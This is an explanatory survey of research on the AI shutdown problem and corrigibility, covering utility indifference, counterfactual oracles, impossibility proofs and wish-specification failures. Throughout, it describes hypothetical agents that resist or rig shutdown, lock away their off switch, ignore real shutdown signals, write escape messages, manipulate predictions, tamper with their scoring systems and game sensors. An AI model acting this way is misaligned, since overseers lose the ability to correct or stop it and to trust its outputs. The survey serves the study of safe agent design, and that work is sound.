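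In *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow describes the complaint that evidential theory favours acts that bring good news even when they make the world worse than the alternatives would. The philosopher David Lewis called this "an irrational policy of managing the news" in 1981, and Soares and colleagues use his phrase to describe the agent with the arm. That agent acts as though committing to press the button on tails could stop the coin from landing tails.

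The agent in their model, however, predicts the effects of its actions correctly, including that the arm will leave the coin alone and press the button half the time. The conditional average is used to calculate the compensation, which is part of the agent's utility function. A perfectly causal reasoner with this utility function would also build the arm, because the function assigns a value of 10 to a tails world with a press. Changing the agent's decision theory is therefore not enough. The designer has to change how the compensation is calculated, and Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might replace the conditional average.

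### Moving probability between cases

A designer might try to protect the agent's score by fixing the weight of each case in advance. Suppose an agent makes paperclips unless somebody presses a button that switches its goal to staples. So that it doesn't care how likely a press is, the designer gives each goal a weight of one half, whatever the real probabilities are:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}E[\text{paperclips} \mid \text{no press}] + \tfrac{1}{2}E[\text{staples} \mid \text{press}].$$

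The agent chooses its policy before it knows how much material it will get. It then receives between 1 and 10 units, with each number equally likely. It can press the button or leave it alone, and then it makes one object from each unit.

| When the agent presses | Average without a press | Average after a press | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the toss of a coin | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| With 6 to 10 units | 3 | 8 | 5.5 |
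| With 10 units only | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |

The agent makes 5.5 objects on average under all three policies. The last policy scores higher because the agent has 10 units only one time in ten, but the staple goal gets half the weight. In effect, the policy moves probability from the poorer cases to the best one. Pressing with 6 to 10 units does not raise the score, because the agent then presses half the time, which matches the weight of one half.

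An agent that can randomise does slightly better still. If it presses on only one in a hundred of the occasions when it has 10 units, the other ninety-nine raise the paperclip average, and its score is about 7.75. Fixing the weights removes the agent's reason to make a press more or less likely for its own sake, but it also gives the agent a reason to pursue one of the two goals only on its luckiest occasions, however rare they are.

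### When sorting fails

An agent can gain from sorting under the compensation rule only if it ties the condition to news it hasn't yet received. Suppose the agent already knows that the coin landed tails. If it presses the button now, it should get 0, because that is what it would have had on tails without pressing.

The compensation has to take account of everything the agent has seen so far. Armstrong's original proposal does this by grouping worlds with the same history up to the event and calculating a separate compensation for each group. Soares and colleagues likewise note that an agent that acts over many steps needs a bonus and a penalty for every partial history. In their coin example, the agent learns the result of the toss and the state of the button in a single observation, so one compensation has to cover both heads and tails.

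In the same way, a compensated paperclip maker that sees it has 3 units and then presses the button gets a bonus of 3. It can avoid this limit by building a helper and going to sleep before it learns how much material there is. Suppose the helper presses the button if it gets 1 to 5 units, and otherwise makes paperclips. The worlds without a press are then those with 6 to 10 units, which average 8 paperclips. The number of staples the helper makes after a press doesn't matter. If it makes 42, the original agent gains 42, loses the expected 42 and receives a bonus of 8. Its expected score is therefore 8 with or without a press, compared with 5.5 if the helper never pressed the button.

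Sorting also fails if the agent can't make the condition depend on the news. If a press is equally likely after heads and after tails, the worlds without a press have the same proportion of heads as all the worlds, so the conditional average equals the ordinary average. Armstrong preferred an event such as a quantum measurement, partly because its probability stays constant.

### Surgery report cards

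Surgeons face a similar incentive when a state publishes their patients' death rates. New York began publishing death rates by hospital in December 1990, and Pennsylvania began publishing them by hospital and surgeon in November 1992. The figures covered coronary bypass surgery, which routes blood around blocked arteries of the heart. A patient counts only if a surgeon operates, so surgeons can lower their death rates by turning away the riskiest patients, without operating any better. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but doctors often know things about a patient's condition that aren't in the records used for the adjustment.

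*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) looked for this effect in the 1987 to 1994 records of Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people. The researchers compared the change in New York and Pennsylvania after the report cards with the change in other states over the same years. They studied bypass patients, whom surgeons can usually choose because most bypasses are not emergencies, and heart attack patients, whom hospitals can't easily choose. They measured how ill patients already were by the cost and length of their hospital stays in the previous year.

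By this measure, bypass patients in the two states became between 3.7% and 5.3% less ill relative to patients elsewhere, while heart attack patients did not. The share of bypass patients who died within a year fell by about one percentage point, a drop that could be mistaken for better surgery. Deaths did not fall among all heart attack patients, the wider group that was supposed to benefit, whether or not they had an operation, and there was weak evidence of a rise of 0.45 percentage points. Heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before did worse, and the share who returned with heart failure rose by more than 2 percentage points.

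Dranove and colleagues warn against reading this as a case against all report cards. Their data cover only the first few years, and the reports may have led some hospitals to improve later. The sickest patients also moved towards teaching hospitals, which could be a benefit if those hospitals treated them better. Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting on everyone with a given illness instead of everyone who has a given operation, which would leave hospitals less room to choose who counts.

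The fall in severity doesn't prove that surgeons selected their patients, because patients can also use report cards to choose surgeons. *Why Are Health Care Report Cards So Bad (Good)?* (Chen, 2009) presents a model in which the existing report cards can reveal which providers are good without causing them to select patients, as long as all providers face the same mix of illness.

Chen and Meinecke (2012), in *Do Healthcare Report Cards Cause Providers to Select Patients and Raise Quality*, tried to separate surgeons' choice of patients from patients' choice of surgeons. They studied a short period in Pennsylvania in the early 1990s when surgeons had a reason to improve their figures but patients couldn't yet see them. The report cards lowered the death rate among bypass patients by only 0.05 percentage points, which Chen and Meinecke take to mean that surgeons neither selected patients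 nor got better at operating.

This weakens the case that surgeons were sorting their patients, but a death rate is less direct evidence of selection than patients' medical histories, and the result covers only one state. In a 1996 survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, however, 63% of cardiac surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

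## Putting the condition out of the agent's reach

Compensation is meant to remove the agent's reasons for influencing the condition, but the agent can still influence it. A designer could instead pick a condition whose probability the agent can't change. Then $p$ is constant in the formula $c + p(m - c)$, and the agent gains nothing by trying to make the condition true or false.

To define such events, Armstrong and O'Rourke give each event $X$ an *indicator* $I_X$, which assigns a number from 0 to 1 to every complete history. The number is 1 if $X$ happened in that history, 0 if it didn't, and something in between if the history leaves the matter open. Partway through, after a history $h$, the policy $\pi$ determines how probable each continuation is, and $I_X^{\pi}(h)$ is the average of the indicator over those continuations. The event is unriggable if

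$$I_X^{\pi}(h) = I_X^{\pi'}(h) \quad \text{for every history } h \text{ and all policies } \pi, \pi'.$$

A fair coin toss meets this definition. The probability of heads is one half before the toss and 0 or 1 afterwards, and no policy changes either value. An agent can still learn about an unriggable event. The robot at the concert bar finds out whether a customer is an adult by asking for ID, but it can't change her age.

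The definition doesn't rule out sorting. Suppose the agent names a side before a fair coin is tossed, and the condition is that the coin lands on that side. Heads is worth 10 to the agent and tails is worth 0. The condition has probability one half whichever side the agent names, so the event is unriggable. But the average value to the agent over the worlds where the condition holds is 10 if it names heads and 0 if it names tails. To prevent this, the designer needs an uninfluenceable event, which the agent can only discover.

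### What would have happened anyway

One way to get such an event is to ask what would have happened if the agent had behaved differently. Armstrong and O'Rourke replace the riggable condition $X$ with a new event $Y$, "$X$ would have happened if the agent had always followed a default policy $\pi_0$". They call this the *policy counterfactual*. If $s$ stands for the state in which everything started, then

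$$I_Y(h) = \sum_s P(s \mid h)\, P(X \mid s, \pi_0).$$

The first factor is what the agent has learned about the starting state. The second is the chance that $X$ would have resulted from that state under the default policy. Neither factor includes the policy that the agent goes on to follow.

For the wristband robot, the default policy is to ask everyone for ID. Under that policy, all the adults and nobody else would have wristbands, so $Y$ is "the customer is an adult". The default would perform poorly, with an average reward of −1 per customer, but the robot never has to follow it.

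At the bar, the robot now gains 1 for serving an adult and loses 1 for serving a minor. A customer who looks under age has a one-in-three chance of being an adult, so serving her is worth $\tfrac13 - \tfrac23 = -\tfrac13$, with or without a wristband. Giving her a wristband at the door leads to no later sale and carries a 2 in 300 risk of a penalty.

The drawback is that the real wristband no longer affects what the robot does. If a manager cuts the wristband off a drunk adult, the robot keeps serving that adult, because he would have had one under the default policy. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that the method is no use when people want to use the condition to actually control the agent.

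The same drawback affects *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, an online proposal that scores each case by the goal people would have chosen if the agent had taken a default action. This stops an agent from building an arm to press its shutdown button when a coin lands tails. If nobody would have pressed the button by default, the tails world still counts as a 0 and the arm gains nothing. But a reader imagined overseers who are either patient or impatient, where only impatient ones would shut down an agent that did nothing. If the agent concludes that its overseers are patient, it can ignore a real shutdown signal. The author agreed that it would work this way.

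### A rare check

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other method, the *causal counterfactual*, still relies on the real condition. It rewards the agent only when certain unriggable events happen, with the events chosen so that the agent can treat the condition as a reliable sign of them.

The robot's event is the human ID check, which happens to a random 1% of customers. The robot gains 1 for serving a customer found to be an adult in a check, loses 1 for serving one found to be a minor, and gets nothing for serving anyone unchecked. It doesn't know who has been checked unless a human corrects a mistake, but it knows that checked adults always have wristbands and checked minors never do. Serving can therefore only raise its reward if the customer has a wristband and only lower it otherwise, so the robot serves only customers with wristbands, as its designers wanted.

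Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that both methods make the robot sort customers by their looks again. With their numbers, the robot's choices for a customer who looks under age have these values, counting both the door and the bar:

| Action at the door | Original rewards | Policy counterfactual | Causal counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a wristband | 0.987 | −0.007 | −0.003 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
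| Ask for ID | −0.667 | −0.667 | −0.997 |

The causal counterfactual gives the robot a weak signal, because 99% of customers don't count. When the robot serves someone who looks adult and has a wristband, it expects to gain only 2/299, or about 0.007. If pouring a drink carried a penalty of 0.01, the robot would stop serving. Multiplying the bar reward by 100 would solve this without changing what the robot does at the door.

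A more serious weakness is that the checks have to be random. If the robot could predict when the human would look, or send likely adults in at the right moment, it could rig the event again, and the proof would no longer apply.

### False thermodynamic miracles

Armstrong looked for an event that even a very capable agent couldn't influence, and suggested using a physical accident so improbable that nobody expects to see it. He called the idea "false thermodynamic miracles". Suppose somebody sends an "ON" signal down a wire to a second machine, and the designers want an agent to plan as if the signal won't arrive. The random motion of particles could, in principle, overwrite the signal on the way. Let $X$ be that event, and say that its probability is $2^{-100}$, or about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. The agent gets a constant $C$ unless $X$ happens, so it maximises

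$$P(\text{not } X)\, C + P(X)\, E[u \mid X].$$

The agent can't change $P(X)$, so the first term is the same for every policy and the agent can raise its score only by improving $E[u \mid X]$. If one plan is worth 10 when the signal fails and another is worth 4, the first scores higher by $6P(X)$. The value of $C$ makes no difference, as with any unriggable condition, though one reader took it to be a low constant that the second term had to exceed.

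The agent knows that the signal will almost certainly arrive, but nothing it does affects its score in the worlds where it does. If it then sees "ON" arrive, the only worlds left that matter to it are those where random motion overwrote the signal with another "ON". From then on it plans on the basis that the signal arrived, and no one has to switch off its earlier pretence that the signal wouldn't.

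In this example, the better plan scores higher by only about $5 \times 10^{-30}$. If the utility outside $X$ differed between the two plans by even $10^{-29}$, that difference could determine which plan the agent chooses. The designers therefore need the utility outside $X$ to be exactly constant, which is hard to achieve in a goal that people have built or trained.

They also need $X$ to be out of the agent's reach. An agent that could disturb the wire might have a reason to cause the accident.

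The wording of $X$ matters too. A commenter asked what would happen if the accident occurred elsewhere, for instance if random motion replaced the zeros that follow the signal with identical zeros. The signal would get through as usual, yet a loosely worded condition would hold. The agent would then care about some worlds in which the signal works, which is what the designers wanted to avoid. Armstrong replied that the definition has to specify the place and other circumstances of the accident. That is reasonable, but it requires the designers to anticipate every accident that would fit their wording.

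Another commenter worried that the agent would give up anything in the ordinary worlds for a small gain in the miraculous ones. The reply was that the set-up is meant to show what an agent would do under a false belief, not to contain the agent. That may be so, but the agent still does not value anything that happens in the worlds people expect to live in.

### An oracle that nobody reads

Armstrong uses the same arithmetic in the *counterfactual oracle*. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. If it is rewarded for accuracy, it can gain by making its predictions come true, like the system whose forecast of a bankruptcy could cause one.

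Suppose Alice asks an oracle to predict a company's closing share price. If nobody reads the forecast, the price will be around 100, and the oracle can predict it to within about 5. But if the oracle forecasts 0 and investors believe it, the price drops to 0 and the forecast is perfect.

The counterfactual oracle gives its answer to a device that has a small chance, say 1 in 100, of erasing it before anyone can read it. After an erasure, an automatic system waits for the true price and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise, Alice reads the answer and the oracle gets no reward, whatever it wrote. When accuracy is rewarded, a forecast of 0 is now off by 100, while an honest forecast is off by 5.

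Alice gets a forecast of what would happen if she never saw the forecast. If she reads "100" and her trading moves the price, the forecast may be wrong. The design is most useful when reading the forecast changes little, or when Alice can work out what it changes.

If the oracle learns from experience, the random erasures have another advantage. The device decides after the oracle has answered, so the oracle can't give one kind of answer for scoring and another for Alice. But it learns from only one answer in a hundred. A critic added that giving the other ninety-nine a reward of 0 could teach it the wrong lesson, since good answers would usually get 0. The critic accepted that this problem goes away if the oracle doesn't update on those episodes.

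Most objections to the oracle are about whether the erasure is as isolated as the argument requires. Since the oracle earns a reward only after an erasure, it would cause one if it could. It would also gain by tampering with the system that scores it, and nobody can look at the answer to check. One critic thought the design only moves the difficulty, because it assumes a scoring system that a far more intelligent machine can't corrupt.

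A subtler version works even if the oracle influences nothing. Suppose it reasons that similar oracles have faced similar questions, and that if it writes a harmful answer, they probably did too. One of them might have persuaded its readers to release it, and might now be about to free the others. Writing the harmful answer would then raise the oracle's estimate of its own chances of release without changing those chances. The erasure doesn't prevent the oracle from managing the news again in this way.

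Several oracles can also undermine one another. If three groups each run one with its own random device, an erasure at the first group doesn't erase the others' forecasts. If each device erases one answer in a hundred, the other two answers are both erased in only one in 10,000 of the cases where the first oracle earns a reward. In the rest, it learns to predict a world that responds to oracles. A commenter feared that the oracles would eventually teach each other to make manipulative predictions. The groups could avoid this by sharing one random device, but they would first have to know about each other and agree.

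Alice creates a similar problem if she asks again after an erasure. Armstrong thought it better to limit repeated questions than to have the oracle assume, as someone suggested, that all its future answers will be erased too. Under that assumption, the oracle would describe a world in which Alice keeps asking and never gets a reply, and he expected her to behave rather oddly in it. With three questions, that world has a probability of one in a million.

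The most persistent objection was that an oracle might optimise for more than its score on the current question. It could write the same escape message every time, accepting low scores until Alice read it and let the oracle out. Armstrong replied that the reward covers a single episode, which ends before Alice reads anything, so an oracle that maximises it has no incentive to influence what happens later. When a commenter asked why anyone should assume this, he answered that the designers choose the oracle's utility function and can train it one episode at a time.

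This answers the objection for an oracle that cares only about its present reward and what its answer causes, but it doesn't show that training will produce one. Even an oracle with the right reward might reason about its successors as it does about its predecessors, if it treats its own choice as evidence about theirs.

### Betting on the improbable

All these agents act on probabilities they know to be false. The oracle answers as if nobody will read its answer, and the robot with the causal counterfactual serves as if a human had checked everyone. The researcher Benja Fallenstein showed how much harm this can do, using a version of utility indifference close to Armstrong's original.

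In Fallenstein's model, the signal from the shutdown button has a tiny chance of not getting through, say $10^{-100}$. The agent changes its goal only if somebody presses the button and the signal arrives. In that case it gets compensation equal to what it would have expected if the signal had failed. Write $s$ for a press and $x$ for the signal's arrival. Before any press, the agent then maximises

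$$P(\text{not } s)\, E[u \mid \text{not } s] + P(s)\, E[u \mid s, \text{not } x].$$

The agent's calculation still uses the true probability of a press, but among the worlds where somebody presses the button, the agent counts only those where the signal fails. If it can influence the signal, it can build the lottery device again, with the failed signal in place of the unpressed button. Fallenstein saw no way to build such a device if the agent can't influence the signal, but didn't prove that none exists.

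The agent can still lose everything in a bet. Suppose it has assets worth 10. It promises a businesswoman that it will press its own shutdown button, and offers her all its assets if the signal arrives. If the signal fails, she has to pay it 100. The probability of failure is only $10^{-100}$, so she is almost certain to win and agrees. The agent's expected assets after the bet are really $110 \times 10^{-100}$, which is practically nothing. But the agent values them at 110, because after a press it considers only worlds where the signal fails. It presses the button, the signal arrives, and it loses all its assets to her.

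The agent's arithmetic is correct, and a more intelligent agent would make the same bet. Choosing a rarer event doesn't solve the designer's problem, because it makes the bet more attractive to the other side.

The false probabilities can distort ordinary planning too. *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* points out that people who try to change an agent's goal and fail will behave unusually. They will try again, try to shut the agent down, or panic at having seen something almost impossible. An agent that plans for a failed signal prepares for these reactions instead of the ones it will encounter.

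With the counterfactual reasoning that Soares and colleagues suggested, the agent could imagine somebody fixing the button at "not pressed" in its model of the world and leaving everything else alone. This solves the problem of the coin and the arm because fixing the button doesn't remove the tails worlds, so the average stays at 5 whether or not the agent builds the arm. But it has a similar drawback. In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, which uses this kind of reasoning, the agent acts as though no mechanism could cause a press.

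*Stop button* is a proposal that also relies on imagined interventions. One critic of it suggested that the agent might lock the doors to its shutdown button and tell its makers not to worry, because they want to press the button for ordinary reasons and it cares only about presses that have no cause.

### Indifference against sane betting

The problem of bad bets extends beyond these designs. Audere (2023) proves in *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* that any agent that is reliably indifferent to an event must take some bad bets, unless its preferences are circular.

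The proof has two conditions, both of which sound harmless. *Weak indifference* concerns an event that the agent shouldn't care about. If action A gives more utility than action B both when the event happens and when it doesn't, the agent prefers A. An agent that chose B would be giving up utility in both cases to change the event's probability. Under *sane pure bets*, if two actions leave the event's probability the same, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.

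Audere then describes a war between Northland and Southland, in which the agent should not care who wins. The agent can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. A winning bet pays 1, and the courier charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he is visiting. The courier is also an eloquent pacifist who will probably persuade whichever king he visits to surrender.

| Courier goes to | Bet on | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected utility |
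|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The four actions are labelled NN, NS, SS and SN, with the destination first. NN and NS give Northland the same chance of winning, and NS has the higher expected utility, so sane betting requires the agent to prefer NS to NN. SS is better than NS by 0.1 whoever wins, so weak indifference requires it to prefer SS to NS. The same two steps with the countries swapped require it to prefer SN to SS and then NN to SN, so its preferences form a cycle.

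An ordinary maximiser avoids the circle by giving up weak indifference. It picks NS over SS to get the 0.8, even though this means choosing which king to visit according to its bet. A compensated agent gives up sensible betting instead. Audere's example is an agent that makes paperclips and can bet on its own shutdown. However likely it is that somebody will press the button, the agent will accept a bet that gains it one paperclip if nobody does and loses it a million if somebody does. Audere also shows that a similar example exists for every utility function that ranks at least one outcome above another, so choosing a better goal won't help.

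Readers mostly objected to the conditions. One noticed that the agent could toss a coin between NS and SN, which earns 0.8 and gives each country an even chance. That is sensible in this war, but it doesn't remove the circle among the four original actions. The same reader pointed out that the coin toss is no longer the best choice if the two payoffs differ slightly.

Another reader doubted that sane betting is desirable. Suppose an AI's goal is to make people more intelligent. It can run careful studies, or it can release a virus that makes people cleverer and also makes them love the AI. Nobody would press the shutdown button in either case, and the virus works sooner, so an agent that bets sanely releases the virus. The example is a good reason not to treat sane betting as a requirement for safety, though the goal seems as much at fault, since it places no value on people's freedom to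 judge the AI. Audere recommends looking for agents that break one of the conditions in a limited and predictable way, and doesn't claim that the shutdown problem has no solution.

### Settling up at the moment of the press

Vladimir Slepnev thinks part of the problem has already been solved. In the discussion of the online essay *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, he disputed the suggestion that nobody had found a good way to switch an agent between two goals. He argued that utility indifference with a known adjustment can switch the agent at any moment without giving it a reason to control the switch.

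In his example, Bob is walking to Tower Bridge in London and will get £1 for every minute he arrives before midnight. Alice carries a transmitter with a button. If anyone presses it, Bob has to go to St Paul's Cathedral instead. The device records where he is at that moment and adjusts his pay so that he expects the same amount as before. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 minutes from the cathedral, it adds £10.

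The adjustment uses Bob's actual position and the traffic at the time of the press, not an average over the worlds in which nobody presses, so Bob can't improve his prospects by arranging for a press whenever he is stuck in traffic. Slepnev adds that an accountant who knows everything that happened could calculate the payment afterwards. That would also stop Bob from gaining by keeping himself ignorant until the press.

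Armstrong and O'Rourke proved that this kind of compensation produces what they call a *seamless transition*, in which the agent pursues the old goal as well as possible until the change and the new goal afterwards.

Slepnev acknowledges that Bob won't spend even a second preparing for a button press. Bob ignores a slightly longer route that would take him close to both the bridge and the cathedral. The switch problem, as usually stated, also requires the agent to want to keep the button working, but Bob has no reason to change the batteries in his receiver. Armstrong and O'Rourke note the related weakness that an agent could delete the compensation from its own goal without expecting to lose by it.

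Audere's proof implies that Bob must also handle some bets badly. Suppose a stranger offers him £1 if nobody presses the button, but wants £1,000 from him if somebody does. If the device compensates him for the loss, Bob accepts no matter how likely a press is. If it doesn't and he has accepted the bet, he has a strong reason to keep Alice away from the button. So Slepnev's claim looks right for the narrow problem, where only the two goals are at stake, but it doesn't extend to an agent that other people can pay.

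### Agents without a preference

Thornley responded to the theorems in *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) by dropping their assumption that the agent's preferences are *complete*. This roughly means that if the agent has no preference between two options, a small improvement to either one will create a preference. People's preferences are often incomplete. For example, someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though she prefers mint with chocolate chips to plain mint.

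Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between *same-length trajectories*. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and two have the same length if shutdown comes after the same number of steps. The agent may prefer a short life with many paperclips to an equally short one with few, but it has no preference between lives of different lengths, however good or bad they are.

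With some further conditions, Thornley derives the rule that an agent choosing under uncertainty maximises expected utility as though it couldn't affect when shutdown happens. Suppose the agent gives early and late shutdown a weight of one half each, and its work is worth 4 if it is shut down early and 10 if it is shut down late. Resisting shutdown would reduce both values by 1 and raise the chance of late shutdown from 0.1 to 0.9. An ordinary maximiser would resist, because its expected utility would rise from 4.6 to 8.4. Thornley's agent compares $\tfrac12 \times 4 + \tfrac12 \times 10 = 7$ for not resisting with $\tfrac12 \times 3 + \tfrac12 \times 9 = 6$ for resisting, so it doesn't resist.

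Such an agent satisfies weak indifference, so it must make some bad bets. If early shutdown is 99% likely, it will still risk 1 to win 2 on a late shutdown, because it treats early and late shutdown as equally likely. But it would refuse to risk 3, whereas the compensated paperclip maker would risk any amount. Audere recommends looking for limited failures of this kind. An agent that scores each length by its average could also try to gain by moving probability between cases with fixed weights, as did the paperclip maker that pressed its button only when it had 10 units.

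To train for this, Thornley gives the agent less reward if it keeps choosing lives of the same length, and prevents it from remembering which lengths it chose before. The agent then learns to choose between lengths at random. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* tests the method on simple agents in small grid worlds, and Thornley reports that it works well there. This is encouraging, but these agents are much simpler than one that understands what shutdown is.

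One worry is that an agent with no preference about how long it runs before shutdown will sometimes resist shutdown at random. Thornley answers that a competent agent never chooses between one certain length and another, because whatever it does leaves some chance of every length. Resisting changes only the probabilities of those lengths, which the agent ignores, so it won't give up anything to resist.

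*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* questions whether choosing at random is the right sense of "no preference". The property that matters for shutdown is that the agent won't give up either option to get the other, and an agent could choose randomly in training without having it. Thornley's proof links random choice to this property through further conditions, so his argument depends heavily on whether trained agents meet them.

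The choice between Slepnev's approach and Thornley's depends partly on whether expected utility is worth keeping. In the discussion of *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, one participant expected that building a useful agent without expected utility would be harder than finding a trick that works with it. Another replied that the record so far suggests there is no such trick.

### Putting obedience first

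Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives up indifference and has the agent value human control above its task. The agent has five separate utilities, for deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. It adds them together, weighted so that the task can never outweigh deference.

In the simplest version, the agent can act at once and disable the switch, wait for a human to approve or stop it, or switch itself off. Waiting scores +1 for deference and the other two score −1. If the task utility $U_5$ lies between $-B$ and $B$, one of the conditions on the weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_5$ is

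$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac12 \alpha_4 + B\alpha_5.$$

With $B = 1$ and weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, the agent gains 20 points for deference by waiting instead of acting. By acting, it could gain at most 12 points for truthfulness, 5 for avoiding irreversible effects and 2 for its task, a total of 19, so it waits whatever the task offers.

This agent doesn't need false probabilities or compensation for a press, and it has no reason to bet against a press at terrible odds. It gets its points for waiting, whichever answer the human gives, so it also avoids the fixed shutdown payoff that Soares and colleagues found delicate.

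Deference doesn't guarantee good results. Nayebi proves that an agent can meet the conditions for corrigibility and still do harm on average. To show that people benefit, he has to assume that they stop the agent whenever they have reason to think its action would be worse than shutting it down, and that shutting it down isn't itself harmful on average.

He extends the result to agents that act over many steps and create other agents. The upper bound on the probability of failure grows with the errors in the learned utilities and in the agent's planning. But if an attacker can modify the agent arbitrarily, no general procedure can decide whether it will ever break the rules, although it is still possible to check whether it will do so within a limited period.

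The guarantee also depends on what the five utilities measure. In the mathematics, a message is truthful if it matches the state of the world. A real system would have to learn to recognise truthful messages from examples, and could give a high score to a message that only looks true. Nayebi accepts that his design moves the risk to this learning step, and regards it as an ordinary problem of gathering good data and testing how well the system generalises.

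## Worlds that pass the test but miss the target

Any condition that a machine has to check, such as truthfulness in Nayebi's design, can admit worlds that pass the test but miss the target. A test with this flaw can still work well for years if such worlds rarely arise on their own.

A search can end up in a world that passes the test but misses the target because that world is easier to reach. Suppose a heating agent gets 10 points when its sensor reads 20 degrees and loses points for the energy it uses. It loses 4 points if it warms the room with a boiler and 0.1 if it warms only the sensor with a lamp. Both methods pass the test, but the agent ends up with 6 points using the boiler and 9.9 using the lamp.

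Look-alikes can also win by scoring higher. Suppose the agent instead gets a point for every degree the sensor reads. The boiler can't heat the room above 25 degrees, but the lamp can bring the sensor to 60. The lamp would now win even if running it lost the agent 20 points, because it would net 40 points and the boiler would net 21.

Neither advantage matters to an agent that takes whichever passing world comes along, regardless of effort or score. If most of the worlds likely to pass also meet the target, the agent will usually end up in one that does. The risk of missing the target therefore depends on both the test and how the agent chooses among passing worlds.

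### The Outcome Pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a device called the Outcome Pump. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If its owner specifies heads and tosses a coin, the coin will come up heads. The pump has no mind and doesn't plan anything.

The owner can also give each outcome its own chance of a reset. If heads leads to a reset 99% of the time and tails 1% of the time, the odds shift from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails. In general, if a world $w$ has ordinary probability $P(w)$ and the pump lets it stand with probability $k(w)$, its final probability is

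$$\frac{P(w)\,k(w)}{\sum_{v} P(v)\,k(v)}.$$

In Yudkowsky's story, the owner uses a wheelchair and can't enter a burning building where his mother is trapped. The pump can't process English, but it can recognise her from a photograph and measure distances, so he sets it to make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air.

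The pump also has a regret button, and it almost certainly resets any world where the owner presses that button. A burning beam kills him before he can reach it. This world meets the condition "the owner doesn't press the button" too, even though it isn't one he wanted.

This example uses invented figures to show how much the graded score matters. Suppose only three events would get the mother out. In one version of the wish, the pump accepts any world where she is outside. In the other, the pump is ten times as likely to keep a world for every extra 10 metres between her and the building.

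| Event | Ordinary probability | Distance | Share if being outside is enough | Share if distance counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters carry her out | 0.2 | 30 m | 95.2% | 0.02% |
| She falls from a window | 0.01 | 10 m | 4.8% | almost 0 |
| The gas main explodes | 0.0001 | 100 m | 0.05% | 99.98% |

With the simple condition, the pump samples among passing worlds without changing their relative probabilities, so a rescue remains 2,000 times as likely as an explosion. With the graded score, the extra 70 metres multiply the odds of an explosion relative to a rescue by ten million. A maximiser that could bring about any of the three events would always choose the explosion, however rare it ordinarily is.

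One reader of the story objected that if a device reruns events until a condition holds, it only samples from what was likely anyway, so it needn't behave like a malicious genie. The reader granted that a score based on distance could cause trouble, but thought some fairly simple wish would be reasonably safe.

Another reader replied that the pump samples from physics, not from anyone's expectations, so it might favour whatever requires the smallest movement of particles. An explosion could require less movement than a fire engine arriving five minutes early. The first reader thought a tiny disturbance would be more likely to corrupt the pump's sensors, or to alter the mother's brain so that she jumps. He also suggested that the fault would then lie with the machine's strange sampling rather than the wish. The other reader accepted roughly this reading, but thought many of the distributions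 people might sample from would be just as strange.

The objection holds when genuine success is fairly likely, but it gets weaker as success becomes rarer. Suppose a rescue has a one in a million chance of happening, and a faulty sensor has a one in 10,000 chance of falsely reporting one. Then in about 99% of the worlds that pass the test, the sensor is wrong. This happens even if nobody maximises anything, because the owner has asked for something less likely than an error in the test.

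Yudkowsky doesn't think patching the wish would help for long. If the owner rules out explosions, his mother may fall from a window and break her neck. If he rules that out too, the wish still doesn't cover her burns, her fear or the people who might die saving her. Yudkowsky concludes that a genie is safe only if it shares all the standards the owner would use to judge the result. In a 2024 note, he adds that the story is about how much information human values contain, and so how much a designer has to get into the AI's goals. He says he never meant it to show that an AI would fail to understand those values.

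### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

A designer might try to avoid writing a wish by letting people inspect possible futures and choose one. Armstrong imagines an evil AI that has to propose future worlds and present them honestly, together with plans for bringing them about. It can choose only which worlds to propose. It would look for a *siren world*, which seems irresistible to the inspectors but contains terrible suffering they don't see. A whole world is far more complicated than anyone's method of inspecting it, so inspectors could miss a great deal.

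The AI is in the story only to show that siren worlds are possible. If they are, a search through every possible future will come across them, even though nobody designed them.

Armstrong also describes *marketing worlds*, which do whatever most impresses the inspectors. Such a world doesn't have to hide anything evil, but it may be poor in every other respect. He thinks a truly good world is unlikely to be a marketing world, because happy people don't spend their time proving to possible observers that they are happy.

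When readers questioned the argument, Armstrong gave some illustrative figures. Suppose one world in $10^{100}$ is acceptable and one in $10^{120}$ is a siren or marketing world. The expected number of each in a random search is the number of worlds searched times its frequency:

| Worlds searched | Acceptable worlds expected | Siren or marketing worlds expected |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{102}$ | 100 | $10^{-18}$ |
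| $10^{120}$ | $10^{20}$ | 1 |
| $10^{125}$ | $10^{25}$ | 100,000 |

In the smallest of these searches, the chance of finding no acceptable world is about $e^{-100}$, or $4 \times 10^{-44}$, and the chance of finding a siren is one in a billion billion. The largest search is almost certain to find both an acceptable world and a siren.

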